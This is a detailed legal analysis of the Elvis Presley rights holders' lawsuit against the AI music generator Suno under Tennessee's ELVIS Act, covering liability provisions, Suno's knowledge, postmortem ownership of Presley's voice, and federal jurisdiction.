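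| Publication, (a)(2) | Publish, perform, distribute, transmit "or otherwise" make a person's voice or likeness available to the public | None; no commercial purpose is necessary | That the use of the voice or likeness was unauthorised |
| Tool, (a)(3) | Distribute, transmit or otherwise make available an algorithm, software, tool or other technology, service or device | Its "primary purpose or function" must be producing the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" | That making that photograph, voice or likeness available was unauthorised |

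For a dead person, permission has to come from the executor, the administrator or whoever inherited the rights.

The Elvis plaintiffs probably rely on all three, but this is unconfirmed. The only source for it is *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (2026), an analysis that ChatGPT-6 wrote and Hetzscholdt published. Among the human reporters, Costa comes closest, writing that the suit relies on a statute that extended liability to companies supplying the tools. The press has not reported the plaintiffs' reasoning on each provision, so the premises below reconstruct what the plaintiffs would have to show.

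### Using a voice to sell something

The use provision is the old 1984 rule with voice added. To win under it, the plaintiffs need four premises:

1. Suno uses Presley's voice when its model sings in it.
2. Suno does so in order to advertise or sell something.
3. Suno does so knowingly.
4. Nobody entitled to consent has consented.

Suno has no obvious defense on consent, except to dispute which company has the right to give it. Its objections about knowledge are much the same under all three provisions.

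Suno's best objection to the claim that it "uses" Elvis Presley's voice is that the user is the one using it. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that Suno argued in the Isbell case that a prompt is the user's act. Its lawyers compared a prompt to a human producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). The older sound-alike cases give this argument some support. Bette Midler and Tom Waits sued the companies behind advertisements that imitated their voices, not the singers who performed the imitations. If the user commissions a Suno track, Suno looks more like the hired singer than like those companies. But neither court had to decide whether the singer was liable too.

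Copyright law has a similar debate about who makes a copy when a machine produces it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record television programmes on its central computers. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed the record button, not the company, made the copy.

The plaintiffs can answer that a Suno user contributes much less than that customer, who chose an existing programme and got that programme back. A Suno user types some words and usually supplies no voice. Suno selected the training data, built the model that generates the singing, and sells access to that model. This answer is strongest when the user asked only for a 1950s ballad and got Presley's voice anyway, and weakest when the user worked to defeat Suno's filter, for example by spacing out the letters of a name. A court could reasonably hold that Suno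 used the voice in the first case but not in the second.

The plaintiffs will find the purpose requirement harder. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024), describes the Act as banning any unauthorised "commercial use" of a person's identity, where the old law had covered only advertising. The enacted text does not clearly go that far. Right of Publicity Roadmap's comparison of the old and new wording shows that legislators deleted the phrase "as an item of commerce" but kept the list of purposes. California's publicity statute, by contrast, expressly covers the use of a voice "on or in products" as well as its use to sell them.

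Suno can say that the voice is, at most, part of the product and not a means of selling it. A subscriber pays before generating songs, so the vocal in a finished song did not persuade that subscriber to buy anything. The plaintiffs could reply that people subscribe because they expect famous voices, and that a free user who gets a good Elvis song may well upgrade. That is plausible, but they would need evidence. Suno said in February that it had more than 2 million paid subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide, and presumably very few of them subscribed because of Presley.

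A California appeals court took a narrow view of commercial use in *Cross v. Facebook* (2017). A country rapper complained that Facebook ran advertisements next to pages where users criticised him. The court held that Facebook had not used his identity merely by selling advertising space beside those pages. Suno is more exposed to liability than Facebook was because its own model produces the voice, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect Presley with a sale.

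A Suno advertisement featuring Presley would help the plaintiffs show that Suno itself is responsible, but the press accounts mention none. Klein reports that Suno withdrew an advertisement involving another singer, Mary J. Blige, after learning that she had not authorised it. According to the Isbell complaint, Suno's paid affiliate marketers published tutorials teaching subscribers how to get around the name filter. These may be the closest thing to an advertisement if one of them demonstrated an Elvis song, although the plaintiffs would also have to show that Suno was responsible for what its affiliates did.

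### Making a voice available to the public

The publication provision fits a song generator better because it has no advertising requirement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that deepfakes could trigger liability even without commercial use. The plaintiffs can argue that Suno transmits a track to a user, that the user is a member of the public, that the track contains Presley's voice, and that Suno knows nobody authorised it.

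Suno can object that the user who ordered the track is responsible for its transmission. That objection seems weaker here than under the use provision, because "transmits" fairly describes what Suno's servers do when they send audio to someone's phone, whoever asked for it. The provision also covers anyone who "performs" the voice, so even the comparison with a hired singer may not help Suno.

A better objection is that one user is not the public. The plaintiffs might respond that "to the public" applies only to the last item in the list, "otherwise makes available", so that transmitting a voice to anybody would be enough. A court will probably reject this reading, because the word "otherwise" suggests that publishing, performing, distributing and transmitting are all examples of making something available to the public. The plaintiffs' reading could also make it unlawful to email a friend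 a home recording of an Elvis impression.

Copyright courts have struggled with whether many separate private deliveries add up to a public one. In the cable case, the New York court held that playing back a customer's own recording to that customer was not a public performance. Six years later, in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Aereo was performing to the public even though it gave each subscriber a separate antenna and a separate copy of a television broadcast. The Court reached this result largely because Aereo's service so closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant to regulate.

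*Aereo* helps the plaintiffs only a little, because many of Aereo's subscribers could watch the same broadcast, whereas Suno's random sampling gives each user a different song. The plaintiffs would have to argue that Suno offers everybody Presley's voice, even though the songs differ. That argument fits the Tennessee provision, which is about making a voice available and does not mention works or recordings. But it would be new, and the copyright rulings rest on a federal definition of public performance that the Tennessee statute lacks.

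Suno lets users publish songs on its site on pages that anyone can open, so a published song in Presley's voice is available to the public in any ordinary sense. Suno would then argue that the user published the song and Suno only hosted it, an argument that involves Section 230, the federal statute on content supplied by others. A user who uploads the song to a streaming service may be in a worse position than Suno, because the user chose to release it and probably knew whose voice it was. But a user who makes an Elvis song and plays it only at home doesn't seem to violate the use provision or the publication provision.

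Press reports don't identify who generated the nearly 50 recordings in the exhibits. If the plaintiffs' own lawyers or investigators did, Suno may argue that it delivered those tracks privately, and to people working for the rights holder. That could make the exhibits less useful than their number suggests. Public tracks made by strangers would help the plaintiffs answer this argument.

The publication provision is still probably the plaintiffs' best route, but its breadth may worry a judge. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds*, another law-firm analysis, suggests that the Act's definition of voice might extend liability to people who can imitate other artists, including cover bands. A judge who wanted to avoid that result could read "the public" narrowly or require clear proof of knowledge, and either would help Suno.

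### What Suno knew

In the use provision, "knowingly" applies to the use, and consent is a separate condition. A company that knowingly uses Presley's voice might therefore be liable even if it honestly thought it had permission. Under the publication and tool provisions, the defendant has to know that permission was missing.

The plaintiffs should be able to prove that Suno knew it had no licence from Presley's rights holders. Suno presumably knows whether it has one, and no licence has been reported. The dispute will be over whether Suno knew that its product was generating Presley's voice.

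Carelessness is probably not enough for liability. In the same bill, legislators changed the rule for newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media so that they are liable if they knew "or reasonably should have known" of an unauthorised use. The publication and tool provisions don't include those words, and courts usually treat such a difference as deliberate. Suno can therefore argue that the plaintiffs must prove what it actually knew rather than what a sensible company would have found out.

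Suno had several warnings. When the major record labels sued in 2024, they brought no publicity claims, but their complaints noted files with recognisable vocals, according to *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. In October 2025 the songwriter David Woulard and other independent musicians brought publicity claims against Suno in Illinois. The Isbell complaint of August 2026 included about 20 examples of what Suno produced from the names of well-known artists, including Buddy Guy, Mavis Staples and Tom Waits.

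Those complaints would show that Suno had heard its models might imitate real singers, but not that it knew about imitations of Presley in particular. Suno can compare itself to a landlord who knows that some tenants in a large building break the rules but doesn't know which ones. The plaintiffs can answer that Presley is among the most imitated singers in history, and that a company that had received a complaint about Buddy Guy would be unlikely to assume its model couldn't imitate Presley.

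Suno's name filters are evidence both for and against it. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide, the company said that it had built filters to block the names of artists, songs and albums, and that it deliberately did not use artist names as a category in its training data. A company builds such filters because it expects people to type those names, so Suno knew that users might try to imitate artists. But the filters are also evidence that Suno was trying to prevent imitations and may have believed it had succeeded.

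That belief gets harder to defend with each report that the filter fails. The Isbell plaintiffs say that users can defeat it by asking for an artist's "tone and phrasing", or by entering the real name of a performer such as the rapper Common, according to 송. They also say that v6, Suno's newest model, still responds to names. Houghton reports one of their examples, in which the name of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. That suggests the system recognised the name, but it is weaker evidence about the voice, because Suno would also produce trombone salsa if it turned the name into a genre, as it says it does.

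In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A court applying Tennessee law might borrow that test. The plaintiffs would then look for evidence of something like a decision at Suno to stop checking outputs for famous voices. Merely failing to check would not meet the test.

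Suno's internal records could matter more than the public warnings. They may show how often users typed Presley's name, whether staff listened to the results, and what the system substitutes for his name. According to Klein, Suno says it turns "Duran Duran" into the tags "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". If the entry for Elvis is "rockabilly, 1950s rock and roll", that supports Suno's account. If it also contains something like "deep male baritone, wide vibrato", Suno's own system contains a description of his voice.

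The plaintiffs don't need those records yet. Federal rules let them allege knowledge in general terms at the start, as long as the surrounding facts make it plausible. In a passage So quotes, the complaint accuses Suno of acting "intentionally, maliciously and fraudulently", but the adverbs add little. The earlier lawsuits and the filter's alleged failures are more likely to get the claim past a motion to dismiss.

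Once Suno received the complaint and its exhibits, it could no longer say it was unaware of those recordings. If any were on public pages and Suno left them there, the plaintiffs would have a fairly simple claim for the period after Suno received the complaint.

### The argument under the tool provision

The tool provision can make a company liable for what it supplies, whether or not it publishes anything itself. The plaintiffs' argument has these premises:

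1. Suno makes available an algorithm, software, tool or service.
2. The primary purpose or function of that thing is to produce Presley's voice.
3. Suno knows that nobody authorised it to make his voice available.

Suno might object that its customers receive songs and never get a copy of the algorithm. That objection is weak, since the Act's list includes a "service". Suno can also argue that the supplier has to know about the distribution of the voice, not just of the software. A company that knows it has no licence to imitate Presley, but honestly believes its product can't do so, would probably not be liable.

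The important objection to the claim about Suno's primary purpose is that its product makes songs in many styles, and most of the vocals presumably don't belong to any identifiable singer. The plaintiffs could point out that the provision covers purpose "or function", so they don't need to prove what Suno intended. But "primary" seems to apply to both words, and songs in Presley's voice are probably a small share of what Suno produces. If each of the 2 million paying subscribers had made only ten songs, and 10,000 of those songs had Presley's voice, they would make up one song in 2,000.

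According to the analysis Hetzscholdt published, the plaintiffs allege that Suno supplies technology "capable of producing" Presley's identity. If that paraphrase is accurate, they will need to allege more, because a great many products can do that.

The bill's drafting history also favours Suno. The provision originally introduced in the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024) covered technology whose primary purpose or function was producing "an individual's photograph, voice, or likeness without authorization". Before passing the bill, legislators replaced "an individual's" with "a particular, identifiable individual's" and added a knowledge requirement ("with knowledge"). A judge who considers drafting history, as many do, would probably conclude that legislators wanted to narrow the provision.

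Some legal commentary misses this change, but a court has to apply the version that passed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm writing after the bill passed, quotes the introduced wording and concludes that the provision is "squarely targeted" at whoever is ultimately responsible for an AI model or platform that lets users create audio, which would include Suno. The summaries by Skadden and Dickinson Wright also match the wording of the introduced bill.

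### Three readings of "primary purpose or function"

The result may depend on whether a court considers the whole service, a single feature, or the model's response to one kind of prompt. The table shows whether each of three products would be an unlawful tool under each reading, assuming that the supplier has the necessary knowledge.

| Product | Whole service | Single feature | Response to one kind of prompt |
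|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Elvis voice cloner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General music generator | No | Only if it has a distinct Elvis feature | Yes, if the prompt yields his voice |
| Audio editor | No | Only if it has something like an Elvis preset | Yes, if a user's settings yield his voice |

The most natural reading is to look at the primary function of the whole service, since people usually describe a product by what it mostly does. But suppliers could easily evade the law under this reading. The maker of an Elvis cloner could add a drum machine, a tuner and a hundred backing tracks, then argue that the voice was a minor extra.

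A court could prevent that by examining features separately. The words "algorithm", "software" and "tool" can all describe part of a product, so an "Elvis" button inside a large program might count as a tool of its own. One argument against this reading is that Tennessee's list lacks the words "component, or part thereof", which appear in a similar list in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal law banning devices that defeat copy protection. The omission may mean little, since state legislators don't always compare their wording with a federal statute, and the risk of evasion seems a better guide to reading the list.

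The press has reported no Suno feature dedicated to imitating Presley. The plaintiffs complain about "Create", which makes songs of every kind. They might try to define the tool more narrowly, as whatever part of the model connects Presley's name to his sound. The Isbell complaint comes close to this by alleging that Suno trained its model "to index musicians by name". The argument would become credible if evidence from Suno's engineers showed that the model had a separate component for each famous singer. But Suno denies having an artist-name field in its training data, and models of this type can learn a singer's sound without a separate component for it.

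The Act would cover Suno if a court judged the service's primary function by its response to a single kind of prompt. The plaintiffs could argue that when a user enters lyrics about Elvis and gets his voice, the service's function at that moment is to produce that voice. But this reading would leave the word "primary" with no effect, because any product has only one function if a court looks at only one use of it. With patience, someone could use an audio editor to adjust the pitch and resonance of an ordinary baritone's recording, add echo and end up with something close to Presley's voice. Few people would say that producing his voice was the editor's primary function.

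A general voice cloner, which copies any voice from a short sample, is harder to classify than any of these. Its maker could say that it targets no "particular" individual because it isn't dedicated to one person. But every time it works as intended, it produces the voice of some particular individual. A court could easily decide that doing so is its primary function, and it would be odd if the Act didn't cover the software that prompted its passage. Suno's product differs because it can work as intended without reproducing anyone's voice.

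Lawyers who have described the provision tend to have makers of voice-cloning tools in mind. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that it extends to the developers and platforms that supply "AI voice-cloning tools". The law firm Benesch gives the example of someone who creates an AI tool "for the purpose of" letting others make songs in the voice of Presley, Reba McEntire or Bruce Springsteen. According to 송, Manatt took a broader view when the Act passed, suggesting that liability could extend to companies that provide the underlying technology and to platforms that host the results. Wilson Sonsini, which quotes the enacted wording, says it is unclear how courts will interpret "primary purpose or function".

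Suno can also argue for a narrow reading because the same section of the code makes an unauthorised use a Class A misdemeanour, a minor crime. Judges often resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they are reluctant to give the same words a wider meaning in a civil case.

### Two comparisons from copyright law

The Supreme Court has twice considered when the supplier of a copying technology is responsible for its customers' copyright infringement. Judges may draw on those rulings in this case but are not bound by them, because both concern federal copyright law and Tennessee's legislature wrote its own test.

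In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to tape programmes at home. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that a seller is not liable merely for supplying a product "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". People mostly used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the majority considered fair use.

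Suno would easily pass the *Sony* test, since most of what its users make has nothing to do with Presley's voice. But the Tennessee test is stricter on suppliers. Even if a tool for cloning Presley's voice had a defence under *Sony* because it had substantial lawful uses, such as parody or licensed projects, it could still fail the Tennessee test because its primary function would be producing his voice.

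*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) would help the plaintiffs more. Grokster and StreamCast distributed free file-sharing software, which people used mostly to share copyrighted music and films. The Court unanimously held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. It pointed to the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, and to their advertising revenue, which rose as people shared more. The companies also had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, although the Court noted that this failure alone would not have made them liable.

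Suno built a filter, and it tells the public that it doesn't want imitations. The plaintiffs' best evidence of encouragement, as in *Grokster*, would be the affiliates' tutorials, if Suno knew about them and kept paying the affiliates. But encouraging some users to imitate famous singers would not make imitation the primary purpose of the whole service, and the tool provision has no separate rule against encouragement. That evidence would therefore help the plaintiffs more under *Grokster* than under the ELVIS Act.

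### No ruling so far

No court appears to have applied the tool provision, or to have decided whether an AI company "uses" or publishes a voice under the other two provisions. The Johnny Cash case concerned a human singer in a commercial, so it would not have tested the tool provision even if it had gone to trial.

The closest ruling is *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a New York case in which two voice actors sued a company that sold AI-generated speech. They said it had cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers under invented names. The judge allowed their claims under New York's publicity statute to proceed. This supports the idea that an AI supplier can itself be responsible for a cloned voice, whatever script the customer types. But Lovo had allegedly offered customers the voices of two particular people, which makes it much more like the Elvis cloner than like Suno.

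The court in the Isbell case may answer this question first. The plaintiffs there also rely on Tennessee law, and The Tokyo Ticker reports that Suno plans to keep fighting. If Suno files a new motion to dismiss in that case, Judge Kelley could have to decide whether the company or the person typing the prompt is using a musician's identity. FindLaw describes that question as open even where the output is not a direct voice clone.

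## Who owns a dead singer's voice, and for how long

The plaintiffs can win only if someone still owns a right in Presley's voice, regardless of who is responsible for a song that imitates it. Presley died in Memphis on 16 August 1977, decades before Suno existed, so Suno could not have wronged him during his lifetime. Some personal claims end at death. For example, American courts generally don't let relatives sue over a libel of someone already dead. The plaintiffs therefore need a postmortem right and must show how it passed from Presley to them.

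### Two courts disagree about Presley

During his lifetime, Presley transferred the exclusive right to exploit his name and likeness to Boxcar Enterprises in return for royalties. His manager, Colonel Tom Parker, owned 56% of Boxcar, and Presley owned 22%. Two days after Presley died, Boxcar sold a licence to the merchandising company Factors for $150,000, and Presley's father agreed to the sale on behalf of the estate.

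A Memphis charity then planned a large bronze statue of Presley and gave an eight-inch pewter replica to anyone who donated $25 or more. Factors objected that the charity was in effect selling Presley souvenirs, and that only Factors had the right to do so. The trial judge allowed the statue but banned the replicas.

The charity won on appeal to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. In *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors Etc., Inc.*, Judge Merritt (1980) found no Tennessee decision on whether the right survives death, so he treated the question as one of policy. He reasoned that people pursue fame for achievement, applause and money in their own lifetimes, and that being able to leave publicity rights to their children would add little to their effort. He noted that the press and the public also help to make a person famous. He also saw no obvious limit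 to an inheritable right, and asked whether it would last forever or cover "Revere Ware" saucepans. He concluded that the names and pictures of the famous dead should be "a common asset to be shared", even where, as with Presley, the person had sold the rights while alive.

Tennessee's legislature rejected that result in the 1984 statute. Justia's *2010 Tennessee Code* (2010) shows that the statute protects heirs even if the person never made money from the rights while alive.

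A Tennessee court addressed the question three years later, in a dispute between two charities. Fans had set up the Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation to support a hospital trauma centre in Memphis. Presley's estate later formed a charity with a very similar name to pay for a fountain near Graceland, his home. The fans sued to dissolve the newer charity, and Elvis Presley Enterprises joined the case to argue that it controlled the name. The fans replied that Presley's name had belonged to everyone since his death in 1977.

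Judge Koch, writing for the Tennessee Court of Appeals in *State ex rel. Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* (1987), classed the right of publicity as intangible property, like a trade name or the goodwill of a business, because a celebrity can use it, sell it and keep others from using it. Property normally passes to heirs. He also gave several policy reasons, including that it would be unfair to let advertisers take value somebody else had created, and that existing licences would be damaged if a name became free to all on the day its owner died. He held that Presley's right survived his death and "remains enforceable by his estate and those holding licenses from the ...".

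Koch based this on the common law and said expressly that he was not relying on the 1984 Act. His ruling rejected Merritt's prediction of Tennessee law, and a state court's view of its own law ordinarily outweighs a federal court's. But the Tennessee Supreme Court has never ruled on the common-law right, as Right of Publicity Roadmap points out.

The court nevertheless set aside Elvis Presley Enterprises' victory because the company had known about the fans' use of the name for over four years, had publicised their activities in its newsletter and had regularly bought tickets to their annual banquet. That might amount to laches, a defence against owners who wait too long while someone else relies on their silence. Suno would find this defence harder to use because it opened its website to the public in December 2023, less than three years before the lawsuit, and Koch put the legal time limit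 for such claims at three years.

### Ten years, then as long as the use continues

Under section 47-25-1104 of the Tennessee Code, heirs and buyers hold the statutory right exclusively for ten years after the person's death. After that, they keep it by using it commercially. The right ends if someone proves that they made no commercial use of the person's identity for two years after the first ten.

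For Presley, the ten years ended on 16 August 1987, so the statutory right could not have lapsed before 16 August 1989, and nothing suggests that it has lapsed since. Koch recorded in 1987 that Elvis Presley Enterprises had licensed 76 products and that about 500,000 people a year were paying to visit Graceland. The licensing has continued since then. The right has no fixed end date. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, it could last indefinitely, though the statute is "not entirely clear".

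However, putting Presley's name on a mug might not count as using his voice. Suno could argue that the right to each part of an identity lapses separately, since the rule lists "name, photograph, voice, or likeness". Legislators seem to have anticipated an argument like this in 2024. The text in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024) says that "use" now includes the commercial availability of a sound recording in which the person's voice is readily identifiable. Presley's records have stayed on sale since his death.

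Suno might answer that Presley's heirs are not the ones selling his recordings. In 1973 he gave up future royalties on his existing recordings in a deal with his record company, RCA, which now belongs to Sony. The lapse rule refers to non-use by an executor, buyer or heir. But the new sentence about recordings doesn't specify who must sell them. Families rarely run their own record labels, so the sentence would achieve little if a label's sales didn't count.

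A bill introduced in February 2026 would have extended the first period from 10 years to 100. In Presley's case, that would have protected the right until August 2077, whether or not anyone used it. BillTrack50's *TN SB2655* (2026) lists the bill as dead since 24 April. The extension would have mattered more to the heirs of forgotten musicians than to a business that sells Elvis merchandise every day.

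### From Presley's will to Authentic Brands

The court in *Crowell* traced the right as far as the 1980s. Presley's will put most of his property into a trust, and the estate formed Elvis Presley Enterprises in February 1981 to run the business. Boxcar's earlier claim may be unresolved, but the estate settled a long dispute in 1983 with Parker, who gave up his interest in the business.

Press reports and company announcements describe the later steps, which no court appears to have examined for this purpose. Presley's daughter, Lisa Marie, inherited the trust's property in 1993. In 2005 she sold 85% of Elvis Presley Enterprises to the entertainment company CKX, in a deal worth roughly $100 million, and kept 15% and Graceland. CKX later became Core Media Group, which sold its interest to Authentic Brands Group in 2013. When Lisa Marie died in January 2023, control of her family interests passed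 to her daughter, the actor Riley Keough. Press accounts of the Suno suit don't give the current ownership shares.

A 15% shareholder owns shares in a company, not 15% of its property. If Elvis Presley Enterprises holds the publicity right, it can sue to enforce that right whatever the size of the family's stake, and Authentic Brands Group does not own the right merely because it controls the company. The contracts would show which company in the group holds the right.

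To get past a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff has to allege facts that make its ownership plausible. Later it has to prove ownership with documents: the will, the transfers into and out of the trust, and any sale between companies. An exclusive licensee also has to show that its licence covers voice, extends to songs made by software, and was in force when Suno generated them. Bringing the owner into the case would also be sensible, so that Suno doesn't face a second suit over the same songs. The plaintiffs may have done this already, because according to So they include both owners and holders of exclusive control.

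The statute is slightly inconsistent about buyers. It makes the rights freely assignable, and its duration rule protects "assigns" (people who receive property by transfer). But the liability provisions, which specify whose permission a user needs, mention only executors, administrators, heirs and devisees (people who inherit under a will). Suno could argue that a company that bought the rights isn't on that list. A court would probably reject this argument, since nobody would buy a right that only the seller could enforce.

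The 2024 amendments also let a record company sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive licence to distribute the singer's recordings. Sony might qualify for Presley, although press reports don't list it among the plaintiffs. Suno could argue that legislators excluded other licensees by naming record companies. The sentence quoted from *Crowell* weighs against that argument, at least for the common-law claim.

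Defendants almost routinely dispute ownership. In the Johnny Cash case, Coca-Cola pleaded that the singer's trust "lacks standing to assert the rights", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The parties settled before any court decided whether the trust had standing.

### A voice right 47 years late

All of this assumes that Presley left a right in his voice, but no Tennessee statute protected voices until 2024. The least settled part of the plaintiffs' ownership case is probably whether the ELVIS Act covers people who were already dead.

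The plaintiffs can start with the wording of the ELVIS Act, which gives every individual, "living or dead", a property right in his or her voice. Rowe, a law student at the University of Chicago, argues in *The Wonder of Two* that the same words in the 1984 Act extended it to celebrities who had already died, including Presley. The ELVIS Act's rules on consent for the dead make no exception for deaths before 2024. Legislators also arranged the title to spell ELVIS. A title can't create a right, but it would be strange if a law with that name didn't protect Presley.

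On this view, the Act isn't retroactive, because the wrong is the unauthorised use of the voice. A song that Suno generated in October 2026 is a new use, even though Presley died long before the Act was passed.

Suno first argues that Presley could not leave his heirs a voice right he never had. The statute describes the right as "descendible", meaning that it passes from the dead person to somebody else, but the legislature created it 47 years after Presley died. Rowe recounts that a court applied the same logic to Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962. It held that she could not control who inherited her publicity right, because neither of the states where she might have been domiciled recognised one that survived death. California's legislature later changed its statute to deal with the problem expressly. The ELVIS Act does not say that a voice right is deemed to have existed when an earlier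 singer died.

The duration rule gives Suno a second argument. The first ten years after Presley's death ended in 1987, and since then the heirs have kept "the property right" only by exploiting it. Suno can argue that they could hardly have exploited a property right in his voice before that right existed. The plaintiffs can point to the new sentence that counts recordings on sale as use. That sentence makes most sense if legislators had long-dead singers in mind, since the right can't lapse until at least ten years after death.

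The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument. Legislatures can give new rights to the successors of dead people, as Congress did in 2018 when it protected recordings made before 1972, many of them by performers who had died. Suno's view would also require a court to read "living or dead" as covering only people who die after June 2024, and the Act contains no such date. Still, no court appears to have decided the point. The Cash case might have raised it, because Cash died in 2003, according to Music Business Worldwide.

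Winning that argument could create a different problem for Elvis Presley Enterprises. In the 2018 law, Congress gave the new federal rights to whoever held the equivalent state rights the day before. Tennessee's legislators relied on general wording about executors, heirs, devisees and assigns to determine who would own the voice right. If that right began in July 2024, Lisa Marie had already sold most of the company and died. Suno could argue that the right belongs to the family, unless the earlier contracts also transferred future rights.

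Contracts of this kind often include a catch-all phrase such as "all rights of publicity, now known or later created", which would probably be enough to transfer the right. Otherwise the family could sign the right over or join the suit. The argument would delay the case and perhaps give Suno a defence for songs generated before the paperwork was complete, but it would not give Suno permission to use the voice.

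### How the common law could fill the gap

The common-law claim does not depend on the 2024 date. When judges recognise a common-law right, they usually treat it as something the law already contained. Koch did so in 1987 when he held that Presley, who died in 1977, had left a right of publicity to his heirs. A court could likewise hold today that this right already included his voice when he died, in which case the right to his voice passed through his will with the rest of his property.

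*Crowell* concerned only Presley's name and image, but its reasoning extends fairly easily to a voice. Presley licensed his name for bubble gum cards as early as 1956, but he earned the fame that sold them largely by singing, and a company that imitates the singing takes value he created. Rowe cites an expert who believes that Tennessee's common law could have come to protect voices without the ELVIS Act.

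The law was less favourable to such claims in 1977, when Presley died. In 1962 a federal appeals court in Boston let the actor Bert Lahr sue over an imitation of his voice in a cartoon commercial. But in 1970 the Ninth Circuit rejected Nancy Sinatra's claim over a tyre advertisement that imitated her recording of "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'". Bette Midler did not win her case until 1988. None of these courts applied Tennessee law, so a judge would have to decide how a Tennessee court would have ruled, with very little precedent.

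Suno can also argue that the 1984 Act replaced the common-law right of publicity. In *Marshall v. ESPN* (2015), college athletes wanted payment for the use of their names and images in televised games. A federal judge in Nashville ruled against them and said the Act "supplants" any such common-law right. Rowe disagrees, noting that *Crowell* recognised the right three years after the Act passed and that the Act makes its remedies additional to any others the law provides. Rowe adds that no Tennessee state court has cited *Marshall*.

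Presley's heirs can also make an argument that the athletes could not. Koch wrote that the 1984 Act should not be read to limit publicity rights that existed before it took effect, because the Tennessee constitution forbids retrospective laws. Presley died in 1977, so if his common-law right included his voice then, the Act did not take that right away, even if *Marshall* is correct about everyone who came later.

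The common-law claim would still give the plaintiffs less than the statute. Its duration and limits are unclear. It also has no equivalent of the statute's tool provision, so the plaintiffs would probably have to show that Suno itself used Presley's voice commercially.

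## How a Tennessee statute applies in a California federal court

Elvis Presley Enterprises is relying on Tennessee law, in a federal court in California, against a company with its headquarters in Massachusetts. That raises four questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Can a federal court hear a claim under state law at all?
- Does a court in California have power over Suno?
- Which state's law governs the claim?
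- If Tennessee's law governs, does the ELVIS Act cover songs that people make or hear in other states?

Jurisdiction, choice of law and the Act's territorial reach are separate questions. A court in San Francisco could have jurisdiction over Suno and still apply Tennessee law. It could also apply Tennessee law and then find that the Act doesn't cover a song made and distributed only in Ohio.

### Hearing a state claim in a federal court

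Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases. These include copyright cases, but a claim under a state statute needs a separate basis for jurisdiction, and the Elvis plaintiffs have two possible ones.

Supplemental jurisdiction lets a court hearing a federal claim also decide a state claim from the same dispute. Under *United Mine Workers v. Gibbs* (1966), the two claims must share "a common nucleus of operative fact". The voice and copyright claims should meet that test, because the plaintiffs accuse one company of building one model from Presley's songs and support both claims with the same recordings.

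But a judge can decline to use this power for reasons Congress listed, including a novel question of state law and the dismissal of every federal claim. The ELVIS Act is very new, so the voice claim could raise such a question. If Suno defeated the copyright claims early, the judge might dismiss the voice claim without deciding it, and the plaintiffs would have to start again in a state court. Federal law would pause the time limit on the claim while they did so.

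Diversity jurisdiction would avoid that risk, since it doesn't depend on the copyright claims. It covers disputes worth more than $75,000 in which no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. Suno is a Delaware corporation with its main office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the complaint in another suit against it, Jamendo (2026). Diversity jurisdiction would therefore be unavailable if any plaintiff were a citizen of Delaware or Massachusetts.

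That may well be a problem, because so many American companies incorporate in Delaware. For a limited liability company, courts count the citizenship of every owner, and Authentic Brands has many investors. Press reports don't give the plaintiffs' citizenship. The voice claim probably depends on supplemental jurisdiction, so the copyright claims would have to last long enough to keep it in federal court.

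### Why California?

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. Courts in Delaware and Massachusetts can hear almost any claim against Suno because it is at home there. WBUR (2026) found its chief executive working in an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Jason Isbell and his co-plaintiffs avoided any argument about jurisdiction by suing in Boston.

In California, the Elvis plaintiffs must establish specific jurisdiction by showing that Suno deliberately directed its activities at the state and that their claims arise from or relate to those activities.

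Press accounts give no reason for the choice of California, but Suno opened a San Francisco office in late March 2026, according to Axios' *AI music generator Suno opens SF office* (2026). The court may also have been convenient for the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to So, they include two attorneys from Skaggs Faucette, a San Francisco firm, alongside the team from Adams & Reese. Presley rights holders had sued Anthropic in the same district two weeks earlier, as Direct Input Music Magazine's *Elvis Presley's Music Owners Sue Anthropic in $41 Million AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reported. That choice is easier to explain because Anthropic is a San Francisco company.

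Music publishers lost eight months trying to sue an AI company in Tennessee, which might otherwise seem the natural place for a claim about Presley. In October 2023, eight publishers sued Anthropic in Nashville over song lyrics. Anthropic had three employees working from their homes in Tennessee and three business customers there, and its model could explain how to make Nashville hot chicken. The judge in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that none of this showed Anthropic had aimed its conduct at Tennessee, so the court had no jurisdiction over the company. The judge remarked that the publishers had risked "a jurisdictional hurdle too high to climb" and sent the case to the Northern District of California.

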